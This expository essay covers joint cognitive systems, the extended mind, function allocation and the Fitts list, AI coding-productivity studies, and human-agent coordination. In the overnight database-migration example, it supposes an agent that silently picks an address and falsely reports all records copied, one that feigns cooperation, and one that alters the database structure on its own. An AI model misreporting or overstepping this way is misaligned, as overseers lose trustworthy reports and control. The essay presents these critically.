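In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the address is one of Otto's beliefs even before he looks it up, because he always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and automatically trusts what he finds there.

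Clark and Chalmers rely on the parity principle, which Blomberg quotes. Under this principle, something in the world is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that people would unhesitatingly call cognitive had it happened in the head. Chalmers later applied the idea to himself, writing in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind* that parts of his iPhone have become parts of him.

Blomberg points out that the extended mind remains centred on one organism even when it includes another person's mental state. Hutchins's navigation team has no such centre, and a joint cognitive system doesn't need one. Clark and Chalmers would ask whether the agent's saved notes are part of the analyst's memory, whereas Hollnagel and Woods would ask whether the notes help her and the agent keep the report accurate. A shared log that everyone consults and nobody fully trusts fails Otto's test, but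 it can still be part of a joint cognitive system.

The two approaches differ even on what trust shows. Otto automatically accepts what is written in his notebook, which is a reason to consider it part of his mind. But an engineer should worry about a user who accepts an agent's notes the same way, because nobody would notice a wrong one.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, carry the extended mind into AI safety. They argue that developers should treat AI as part of the user's self, and that safety has to come from the person and the AI regulating each other rather than from external constraints on the AI. One of the measures they suggest for how closely the two are coupled is mutual information, which is how much one can learn about the AI's decisions from the person's:

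mutual information = uncertainty about the AI's decisions − the uncertainty that remains once the person's decisions are known

Suppose an AI recommends "approve" and "reject" equally often, and a person copies every recommendation. Each recommendation carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and the person's decision removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. Yet this person regulates nothing, so close coupling is not the same as control, which is what an engineer needs to measure. Gutoreva and colleagues call this danger cognitive surrender, and the other measure they suggest, how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, would reveal the copying.

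### Objections

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing a connection with membership. They have in mind an argument of roughly this form:

1. Otto and his notebook constantly affect each other.
2. Whatever is connected to a cognitive process in this way is part of that process.
3. So the notebook is part of Otto's cognitive process.

Adams and Aizawa accept the first premise and reject the second. In one of their examples, a metal strip in a thermostat expands as it warms and switches off a heater. The strip and the heater affect each other, but only the strip expands. They hold that cognition likewise has its own distinguishing features, including representations that, unlike words in a notebook, have meaning without anyone interpreting them. According to Blomberg, they consider it a contingent fact that all processes with these features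 happen in brains, and they would classify Hutchins's work as a theory of "naturally occurring computation".

One way to resist this is to argue, as Facchin does in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, that as cognitive science now stands, nobody can identify conditions that pick out all and only the cases of cognition. If so, Adams and Aizawa cannot use such conditions to exclude the notebook, though their opponents cannot use them to include it either.

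Kaplan offers a test, mutual manipulability, for telling components from background causes. Something is a component if changing it changes the whole process and changing the whole process also changes it. Cutting the power stops the analyst's research, but giving her a different research question doesn't change the voltage, so the power supply is a background cause. The search results in the agent's memory are a component, because different results would change her report and a different question would change the results. The tariff pages on the government's server are not, because a different question would leave them unchanged. Hollnagel and Woods's questions also put those pages outside the system, which is some evidence that the boundary follows real differences.

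Kaplan's test can show that the search results are components of the research. Adams and Aizawa could accept this and still deny that the research as a whole is a cognitive process.

Hollnagel and Woods do not need to settle this dispute, because they never rely on the second premise. They include a part in the system because of what it does for control, and control does not have to be a mental process. Gentry (2020) takes a similar approach in *Extended Control Systems*. He notes that extended cognition has attracted many objections, and argues instead that artefacts can implement control and that people and artefacts can together form extended control systems.

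One version of the objection should concern an engineer. A person can be part of a control loop (a cycle of acting, observing the result and adjusting) without controlling anything. The shop's engineer approved the agent's repair, so the company's records presumably show a human approval. But if the engineer would have approved any summary of that length, the approval only delayed the repair. The company can check for this by submitting a deliberately faulty proposal in a test environment and seeing whether the engineer stops it.

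A separate complaint is that the definition makes almost everything cognitive. If a cognitive system is anything that adjusts its behaviour to maintain order, then bacteria and companies qualify, and calling something cognitive is not very informative. Hollnagel and Woods reinforce this complaint by writing that all work is cognitive. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reports the same warning about permissive definitions from researchers who think that cognition requires something specific, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols. The paper itself treats cognition as a matter of degree, and compares cells, brains and human-AI combinations by their complexity in several respects.

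The definition excludes the heated fluid, and also a nomogram on its own, which never changes what it does. Baxter writes that in practice the field concentrates on a narrower set of joint systems, in which getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable or events move at a pace that the user does not set. A hammer normally meets none of these conditions, but an AI agent usually meets at least the first two.

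Still, the critics are right that the word "cognitive" explains little. According to Blomberg, Rupert accepts that groups of people and tools may act as computational systems of a sort, but sees no explanatory benefit in calling them cognitive. If an engineer replaced "joint cognitive system" with "joint control system" throughout a report on the double refunds, the recommendation to list every setting about to change would stay the same.

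Calling a machine a cognitive system can still mislead designers. Lintern objects that Hollnagel and Woods treat machines as possible team players, which suggests that machines have intentions on a par with people's. In his view, people reason and devices only support their reasoning. That generalisation was safer in 2007 than it is now that AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks, but his practical worry remains a good one. A designer who hears that an agent is a cognitive system may assume, though the definition gives no grounds for it, that the agent will notice what a human colleague would, such as that restoring an old file could undo somebody's correction.

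The last objection is that the boundary is arbitrary because it moves with the purpose of the analysis. The critic argues that an explanation should be about something that exists whether or not anyone studies it. Since the analyst's purpose sets the boundary of a joint cognitive system, the critic concludes that the system does not exist independently of the study and that nobody can use it to explain anything.

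The parts and their effects on one another exist whatever boundary the analyst chooses, so the conclusion does not follow. The Open University teaches that the elements of a system exist "out there", while the writer decides how to group them. Once the analyst has fixed a purpose, the two questions have answers that she can get wrong. For example, she can be wrong about whether the contract lets her company stay on a fixed version of the model. Biologists meet the same difficulty with xenobots, tiny machines built from living cells. The cells are real wherever the boundary is drawn, but Solé and colleagues observe that it is unclear where such a system ends, since the people, AI design tools and robots that develop it are also part of the causal network.

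The objection about the choice of purpose is the one engineers most need to take seriously. A vendor investigating a wrong tariff report can choose to ask how customers should write their instructions. It will then study the analyst and treat its own model as a fixed background, much as the psychologist in the refunds case studied only the engineer. The two questions do not prevent this, because the vendor can answer both honestly. Baxter says that analysts should make their boundaries explicit, which at least allows someone else to repeat the investigation with the model inside the boundary.

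The second question is also circular, since one must already have a system in mind to ask what it can control. The natural solution is to start with the person who has the task and add parts one at a time, but each addition can change what else the system controls. The analyst cannot control which version of the model she uses, but her IT manager can, so adding him also brings the version inside the system. Adding the company's lawyers might bring in the vendor's duty to announce updates. For Friday's report the process stops quickly, because nobody can renegotiate a contract by then. A study of the coming year has no such deadline, so whoever conducts it has to choose a stopping point and justify it.

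## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Once a designer knows which people and machines belong to a system, someone must decide who does what. Engineers call this function allocation, and their best-known guide to it is about thirty years older than Hollnagel and Woods's field. Engineers who follow the guide compare people with machines one ability at a time and divide the work accordingly. In 1997, Woods and two colleagues argued that this approach rests on the false belief that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. They called this belief the substitution myth.

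### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote an 84-page report on the future of air traffic control. In it they listed 11 abilities and said for each whether people or machines had more of it. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the list, which runs as follows in slightly shorter words:

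| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
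| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

(Inductive reasoning draws a general conclusion from particular cases, and deductive reasoning works out what follows from given premises.)

Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Many engineers nevertheless treated the list as a rule. Applied literally, this means breaking the work into functions and assigning each one to a person or a machine, depending on which performs it better. In the online shop, a machine would compare two configuration files line by line, and a person would decide whether to compensate an angry customer.

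Practitioners weigh more than performance when they divide tasks between people and machines. The Usability Body of Knowledge's *Function Allocation*, a short reference entry for designers, also mentions cost, fatigue, hazards, ethics and whether people want to do the job. It allows designers to share a single function between a person and a machine.

### Levels of automation

Fitts and his co-authors described four ways to divide air traffic control between people and machines, from fully automatic control to control by people with better displays. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated in 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single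 suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, and at level 8 it does so only if asked. At level 9 it informs the person only if its program calls for it, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

The agent that repaired the shop's checkout worked at level 5, since it needed the engineer's approval. But Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also applied these levels separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The agent gathered and analysed the evidence almost alone, and the engineer took part only in choosing the action. Calling the whole arrangement "level 5" therefore overstates the engineer's part.

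Automation helps while it works, but a known drawback of high levels of automation is that failures do more harm. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. It is less certain whether the scales predict what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with a fellow researcher that such models may leave a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation.

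The discrepancy may arise partly because the scales treat a function as the same at every level. On the scale, approving a repair looks like a small task left over from choosing one, but it is a different job.

### The substitution argument

Written out in full, the reasoning behind a literal use of the list goes like this:

1. The work consists of tasks that a designer can assign separately.
2. Each task has a better performer, either people or machines.
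3. Handing a task to its better performer leaves the other tasks as they were.
4. So the people and machines together do best when each task goes to its better performer.

A manager who calculates the benefit of an AI agent by adding up the minutes it saves on each task relies on an assumption very like this one, though few engineers would endorse it and Fitts would not have.

### Whether tasks come apart

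*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes a careful case against the idea that tasks are separate. Bainbridge wrote mainly about plants that run continuous industrial processes. She observed that operators who controlled such a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions about the plant, and controlling it kept this knowledge fresh.

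A designer who automates normal control and leaves emergencies to the operator takes away the work that used to teach the operator what they need to know in an emergency. Similarly, an engineer in the online shop who only approves repairs may never learn that the checkout and refund settings share a file, which they would eventually have discovered by searching the logs by hand.

Some tasks do seem separable. Bainbridge writes that when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, fresh knowledge of the process would not help the operator, and the response has to be automatic. With the MD-80's speed markers, pilots no longer had to remember four numbers, and Hutchins gives no sign that they needed the practice. Designers have to check whether each pair of tasks can be separated, and they often lack the information to do so. De Winter and Dodou quote Peter Hancock and Stephen Scallen,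 who complain that allocation is "chronically underspecified" because nobody ever knows enough about a situation to describe every task in it.

### Whether each task has a better performer

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct, but he still thought the list was a mistake. De Winter and Dodou report his argument that a comparison needs a common measure, and that the available measures suit machines. To the extent that an engineer can describe a person's work in those terms, a machine can replace the person. Designers who compare people with machines will therefore, he concluded, end up removing the people. Jordan saw people as flexible but inconsistent and machines as consistent but inflexible, so he thought designers should combine them rather than rank them.

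AI models have weakened this argument. Jordan, like others after him, assumed that a machine can do only what somebody has described exactly. A model learns from examples, and can summarise a dispute with a supplier even though nobody has written down how. Machines are no longer always inflexible or consistent, so Jordan's contrast no longer explains why ranking them against people should fail.

Critics have pointed out that a list of what people and machines each do better gives no answer when both do a task well or both do it badly. The better performer can also change from one hour to the next. Bainbridge cites a simulator experiment in which people controlled a single variable better by hand, but got better results with an autopilot when they also had to deal with the rest of a cockpit. In such a case, who is better at the task depends on what else the person has to do, so the task is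 not separate from the others.

### What happens to the remaining tasks

Bainbridge's main argument is that automating some tasks changes the others. She writes that a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them still leaves them the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, usually including watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

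Taking over from an automated system becomes harder because manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Takeovers also happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary control.

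Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that a company cannot fill the job with unskilled people, since they would not know what to look for.

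She also describes a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. (She offers this as evidence of how much their skill mattered to them.)

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue more generally that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Their title mocks an acronym for the list, "men are better at, machines are better at". In their view, a more detailed list would not help, and designers should instead ask how to make people and automation "get along together". They also deny that people and computers have fixed strengths. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses rather than replacing a human weakness.

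Bainbridge's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. She argues mostly from mechanisms, with support from small studies, and shows that the tasks left to people can get harder. In one study she cites, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more during emergencies in the aircraft itself, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think. The autopilot therefore changed the rest of their work in both cases, but made it worse only in the first and improved it in the second. She also wrote that the Fitts list approach was "no longer sufficient", which is a much weaker criticism than calling it useless. Still, the problems she described have lasted. Strauch's later review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits her with foreseeing concerns that have since led to accidents.

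### In defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou argue that engineers still cite the list, despite so much criticism, because it is a good scientific theory. It is simple, covers mental as well as physical work, and captures what they consider the most important regularity of automation, that people automate a function when a machine does it better. In most automated systems, machines collect the data and handle routine control while people diagnose, plan and decide, much as the list would predict. They add that the critics' preferred theories are hard to prove wrong and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function. Lintern similarly complained that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously propose dropping function allocation.

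Knowing that automation transforms practice is little help to an engineer who has to decide whether an agent may edit the refund settings. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, found that the field had made little progress with allocation in the 60 years since engineers recognised the problem. In a more promising version of the method, the designer lays out several possible divisions of the work and compares their effects on job quality, trust and performance. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) credits this version to a review by Roth and colleagues.

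But de Winter and Dodou defend the list by reinterpreting it as an explanation of decisions that designers have already made. They say it was never meant to guide new ones. The critics object to using it as a guide, so the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The pattern is also hard to disprove, because if a company leaves a task with people although a machine would do it better, one can always attribute this to cost.

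Their best argument is that Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they break down, and expected pilots who relied on an autopilot to lose some of their skill in flying by hand. Fitts and his co-authors made these points 32 years before Bainbridge, which their critics rarely acknowledge. The warnings show that Fitts did not believe in the substitution myth, but they don't excuse the list, because they appear elsewhere in the report and an engineer who consults only the 11 entries will not find them. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a "trap" by trying to make a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

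### The entries in 2026

Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls Fitts's list "well out of date" because sensors and computers now outperform people at many of the things Fitts said people did better. He is referring to navigation and collision-avoidance aids, and AI models have since taken the change much further. Instruments detect fainter signals than any eye or ear, software recognises faces and voices, and databases hold more than anyone could memorise. Machine learning is a form of induction, because it derives general patterns from examples. Machines can also improvise. For example, when a coding agent's test fails, the agent will usually try another approach without waiting for instructions.

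Judgement is harder to score. The word refers partly to skill, which tests can measure, and AI models do well on many of those tests. It also refers to the authority to decide what matters, such as whether the shop should keep its checkout running at the risk of wrong refunds. A company may reserve that decision for its staff no matter how well an agent would make it.

Some entries in the machines' column have also become doubtful. A language model, unlike ordinary software, may not perform a routine task the same way every time. Developers also have great difficulty removing a single fact from a trained model, whereas a program can erase a stored number completely. "Machines" in the Fitts sense now covers at least two kinds with different strengths. Ordinary software should count the changed settings, and a model should explain them in plain language.

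Updating Fitts's list does not settle the dispute over substitution. When machines overtake people on an entry, applying the list literally gives machines another task, and someone still has to ask how this affects the tasks left to people. A fully up-to-date list would raise the same question, probably more often, because it would assign more tasks to machines. Pointing out old entries does not strengthen the critics' case either, because Fitts himself limited the comparison to his own time.

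The list matters to the dispute only if machines do every task, because then no human task would be left to change and the critics' objection would no longer apply. Bainbridge thought that people would always keep a substantial part of the work, for reasons other than efficiency. Automating some tasks may cost more than the product is worth, and the public may refuse to accept an unstaffed dangerous plant. These reasons don't depend on whether people or machines perform better, although costs and public attitudes can also change.

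### METR's trials with software developers

Researchers have now measured how handing part of a software task to AI affects the time the whole task takes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers described the tasks they planned to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

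That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Some ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

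The slowdown of early 2025 counts against the manager's method of adding up saved minutes, but it does not specifically support Dekker and Woods. Perhaps the developers spent longer checking and correcting the AI's code than they would have spent writing it, and this would be a new task of the kind Dekker and Woods predict. But perhaps the AI of that time was worse than these developers at these tasks, in which case an accurate Fitts list would have assigned the tasks to the developers.

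One later finding fits plain substitution quite well. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could tell in advance, to some extent, where the machine performed better.

The critics can cite METR's measurement problems. Comparing work with and without AI requires the task to be the same both times. Some developers told METR that with agents they attempted different kinds of task, or that the finished work differed in quality, documentation or the number of tests. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing tasks and developers. But they are the kind of changes in practice that Dekker and Woods describe, and comparing minutes per task cannot measure them.

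### From lines of code to finished releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work from the first line of code to finished software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers save their changes in bundles called commits, submit them to colleagues for review as pull requests, and package a project as a release that others can install.

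In this observational study, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never did but was active on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI may now use it privately. They compared each developer's weekly output with their own earlier average. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, first for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and then for agents that write code while the developer supervises.

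| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding agents that work without supervision brings the total increase in commits to 180%, but releases rise by only about 30%. More new apps appeared in four app stores from mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase.

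People who adopt a tool may be about to work harder anyway. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by about 23%, far less than the agents did. The figures for releases are less reliable. They cover only developers who had already published releases, and the estimated effect was close to zero for two of the supervised agents when taken separately. The study also doesn't measure quality directly.

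*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US, but according to the summary of its dataset, this increased code contributions by 3.6%.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before it with further effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

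[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, so 1% more code yields about θ% more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code makes up for a lack of effort at the next stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. The gain cannot exceed 26% however much code is added, because somebody still has to review the code and fit it together.

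A tool's effect therefore depends on where it is used in the chain as well as how much it improves its own stage. A modest improvement near the end can add more to finished software than a large one at the start, because there are fewer later stages to reduce its effect. Comparing how well people and machines do each task does not account for this.

The same caution applies to figures from AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, although agents tend to write longer code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

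The gap between code and releases could arise even if the critics of substitution were wrong. The formula holds human effort at the later stages fixed, so it assumes that the other tasks stay as they were, which the critics deny, and the gains still shrink. Speeding up one machine on an assembly line has a similar result without changing the kind of work anyone does. The gap does show that a manager can't work out the overall gain by adding up saved minutes. But it is consistent with giving each task to whoever or whatever does it better and expecting a modest gain, which is roughly what autocomplete seems to have brought.

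The critics' argument fits agents better. In another part of the model, an agent's output has no value until a person reviews it, so delegating the writing changes the developer's work from writing code to reviewing it. The size of this change is unknown because Demirer and colleagues measured what developers produced, not how they spent their time. It is also unclear from their data whether developers simply have more code to review or whether reviewing an agent's code is harder than reviewing a colleague's.

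## What coordination requires of people and machines

A developer reviewing an agent's code relies on the agent to report which parts it never tested, and the agent can't continue until the review is done. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich, Woods and colleagues, 2004; in print 2005) calls this kind of work joint activity. The chapter starts from ordinary conversation because the psychologist Herbert Clark had shown how much coordination two people need just to talk.

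Joint activity requires that the parties intend to work together and that what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, and two researchers who each write half a paper and then join the halves are only working in parallel. The parties do not need to share a goal. Motorists on a busy road have little in common beyond wanting to arrive unhurt, yet they constantly adjust to one another.

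It is hard to say whether an AI agent intends anything. The second condition, interdependence, is easier to check because anyone can observe whether the engineer's next step depends on the agent's last one. This dependence alone creates most of the need to coordinate.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions relevant to the work that the parties share and know they share. Clark argues in *Common ground*, a chapter of his 1996 book, that people can base joint action only on information they think the others have too. Common ground makes short messages possible, as when a relay runner shouts "stick" and the runner ahead puts a hand back for the baton. Klein and colleagues regard common ground as something people continually test and repair, because it weakens as each party sees different things. The parties don't need to have the same knowledge or views, and differences can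 even help if they have to reconcile them.

### An agent stuck at two in the morning

Suppose the online shop is replacing its customer database. An engineer tells an agent to copy 40,000 customer records into the new database overnight, then goes to bed. At 2 a.m., about halfway through, the agent reaches a customer with two addresses, but the new database can store only one per customer. The same problem turns out to affect 1,200 customers.

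According to Surfing Complexity's *Designing like a joint cognitive system* (2021), the most popular example of common ground in software is an ad hoc group of engineers dealing with an outage. The overnight copy is slower but places much the same demands on the parties, one of whom is asleep.

Klein and colleagues start with an agreement, usually unspoken, that they call the Basic Compact. Each party undertakes to give up some short-term goals of its own for the sake of the joint work, to help repair misunderstandings, and to tell the others before dropping out. If the agent keeps to such an agreement, it copies the 38,800 simple records, leaves the rest alone, and states in the first line of its report that the job is unfinished. If it doesn't, it might copy whichever address comes first and report that all 40,000 records are in place. Stopping at 2 a.m. without a message would also break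 the agreement. The engineer could have planned around an agent that stopped, but she still believes it is working. (An agent could also feign the agreement, and then nobody could take its reports at face value.)

A message helps only if it reaches someone. Elmqvist and colleagues distinguish channels that are available from those that suit the situation. Chat is available at 2 a.m., but it is unsuitable for a problem that cannot wait until morning.

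Such an agreement is difficult to make through a go-between. In one of the chapter's examples, Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If a friend arranges this and Bob never hears from Alice, he may see her turn into side streets, conclude that she is lost and drive off, leaving her to go back and look for him. Users of AI agents are often in Bob's position. Whoever wrote the scaffold's instructions may have told the agent to report obstacles, but the engineer has not seen those instructions and can only guess.

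The parties also have to be predictable to each other. If the engineer knows that the agent always leaves a problem record in the old database and changes nothing else, she knows where to find the 1,200 customers before she reads the report. A more resourceful agent might add a second address field to the new database, but this could crash the shop's invoicing program, which expects one address. Klein and colleagues observe that intelligence and autonomy make a system less predictable, since a system that can handle more situations can also do more unexpected things. Drivers who have to break the usual rules, perhaps to get someone to hospital, can switch on their hazard lights. An agent could similarly announce that it is about to depart from its routine, and wait before doing so.

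One simulator study in the chapter shows what happens without such a warning. Pilots had programmed their aircraft's automation with altitude limits for an approach to one runway when air traffic control moved them to another. The limits still applied, and a human colleague would have kept them, but the automation deleted them when the pilots entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Another 12 noticed too late to stay within the limits, and the other two recovered in time.

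Machines also need to predict what people will do. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, argue that machines need a model of the people they work with. They modeled individual players in a search-and-rescue game who had to choose between treating every victim they met and treating critical victims first. After each choice, the researchers could replace the model's decision in its memory with the player's, so that later predictions drew on what that player had done. A similar model of the engineer might predict that she would want a phone call about 1,200 records but not about three.

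Klein and colleagues had already pointed out that the more a machine adapts to its user, the harder it is for the user to predict, and the less willing the user may be to adapt in return. A fixed rule, such as phoning about any problem that affects more than 100 customers, would be cruder, but the engineer would know it in advance.

The agent must also accept new instructions during a run. At 7 a.m. the engineer reads the report and tells the agent to keep the delivery address and put the billing address in the notes. A well-designed agent applies this to the 1,200 remaining records and leaves the finished ones as they are. A badly designed one accepts new instructions only at the start of a run, so she has to begin again, or it acknowledges her message and carries on as before.

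Klein and colleagues also describe limits that separate software enforces on an agent and that people can change while the agent is running. A faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself from them. For instance, the scaffold could have refused any command that altered the structure of the new database, which would have protected the invoicing program whether or not the agent cooperated. But such a limit can only block actions, so the agent would still need another way to find out which address the shop needs.

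Finally, the parties have to repair their common ground, but they often don't notice when it needs repair. Everyone at the shop knows that a customer's second address is the one for parcels, and the engineer assumes the agent has this information too. The agent's files don't include it, so nothing prompts the agent to ask, and the lack of a question makes her more confident that it has the information. Klein and colleagues call this pattern the fundamental common ground breakdown and found it repeatedly in the incidents they studied.

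An honest answer can make the breakdown worse. In another simulator study, an airliner's crew suspected that a fuel gauge was faulty. A real leak would have made one wing lighter, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no. He was struggling to hold the aircraft level, but he was managing, and he assumed the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to work out that they were losing fuel. An engineer who asks an agent whether it had any problems may likewise get an accurate "no" because no command failed. She would learn more by asking how many customers had two addresses.

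Clark's "joint action ladder" helps explain why acknowledgements reassure people too much. A recipient must notice a message, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts on a message has probably read it, but an agent's reply that it has received an instruction is evidence only of the lower steps and doesn't show that the agent understood the instruction.

Klein and colleagues doubt that asking the recipient to repeat the message is an effective remedy, since people tend to check what they are unsure of, and the damage comes from what they wrongly take for granted. They prefer explaining the purpose of a request. If the engineer had written that Monday's parcels must reach their customers, the agent might have worked out which address mattered. It could also have converted three records and shown her the result before changing the other 1,197.

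Coordination takes time. A relay team with 24 runners on a 400-metre track would always have a fresh runner, but it would lose the race because of the time spent on handovers. Similarly, an agent that phoned the engineer 1,200 times, once for each customer, would be open, predictable and easy to redirect, but it would interrupt her so often that she would switch it off.

### From requirements to a design

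Advice about teamwork is usually too vague for an engineer to build from, so Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) reduce it to three properties in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people. Observability means that each party can see what matters about the other's status and about its knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means that each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, by a command or just a warning. Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide enough of each property for the work, and warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little.

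How much is enough depends on who needs whom. A dependency is "hard" if one party cannot do a step without the other, and "soft" if help merely makes the step faster or more reliable, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain. The designer lists the steps, notes who can do each one and who could help, and derives the requirements from there. Applied to the database, the method might produce this:

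| Step | The agent alone | The engineer's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a record with one address | Can do it | Not needed | A running count of copied records |
| Notice a record that doesn't fit | Usually can | Makes it more reliable (soft) | A sample of copied records for her to inspect |
| Decide which address to keep | Lacks the knowledge | Necessary (hard) | A view of both addresses, a pause at this point every time, and a way for her rule to change what the agent does |

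Each remedy can create a new dependency. A blind person who gets a guide dog for help with obstacles now has to tell the dog where to go. If the engineer has to choose the addresses, the agent needs a way to wait for her, and someone has to decide what it does if she never answers. Johnson and colleagues discuss an earlier robot that sent its user a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If the user took too long to answer, the robot decided for itself. The same default would let the database agent choose an address while the engineer slept, which is acceptable only if she can undo the choice before the parcels go out.

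Johnson's team used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a tap. The team first automated grasping the hose by replaying a recording of a successful attempt. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the replay gave the operator no chance to do so. The team next let the operator step through the recording and see each coming action, but a failed step still meant starting over. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over the five hose runs, the team used about 50 such recordings. Eight did not achieve their purpose, but the operator recovered each time.

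The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in walking software and operator skill. The successive versions of the hose task are better evidence, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator gained more ways to see and steer. But the team was presumably also getting better at the task over that time.

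### Teammate or instrument

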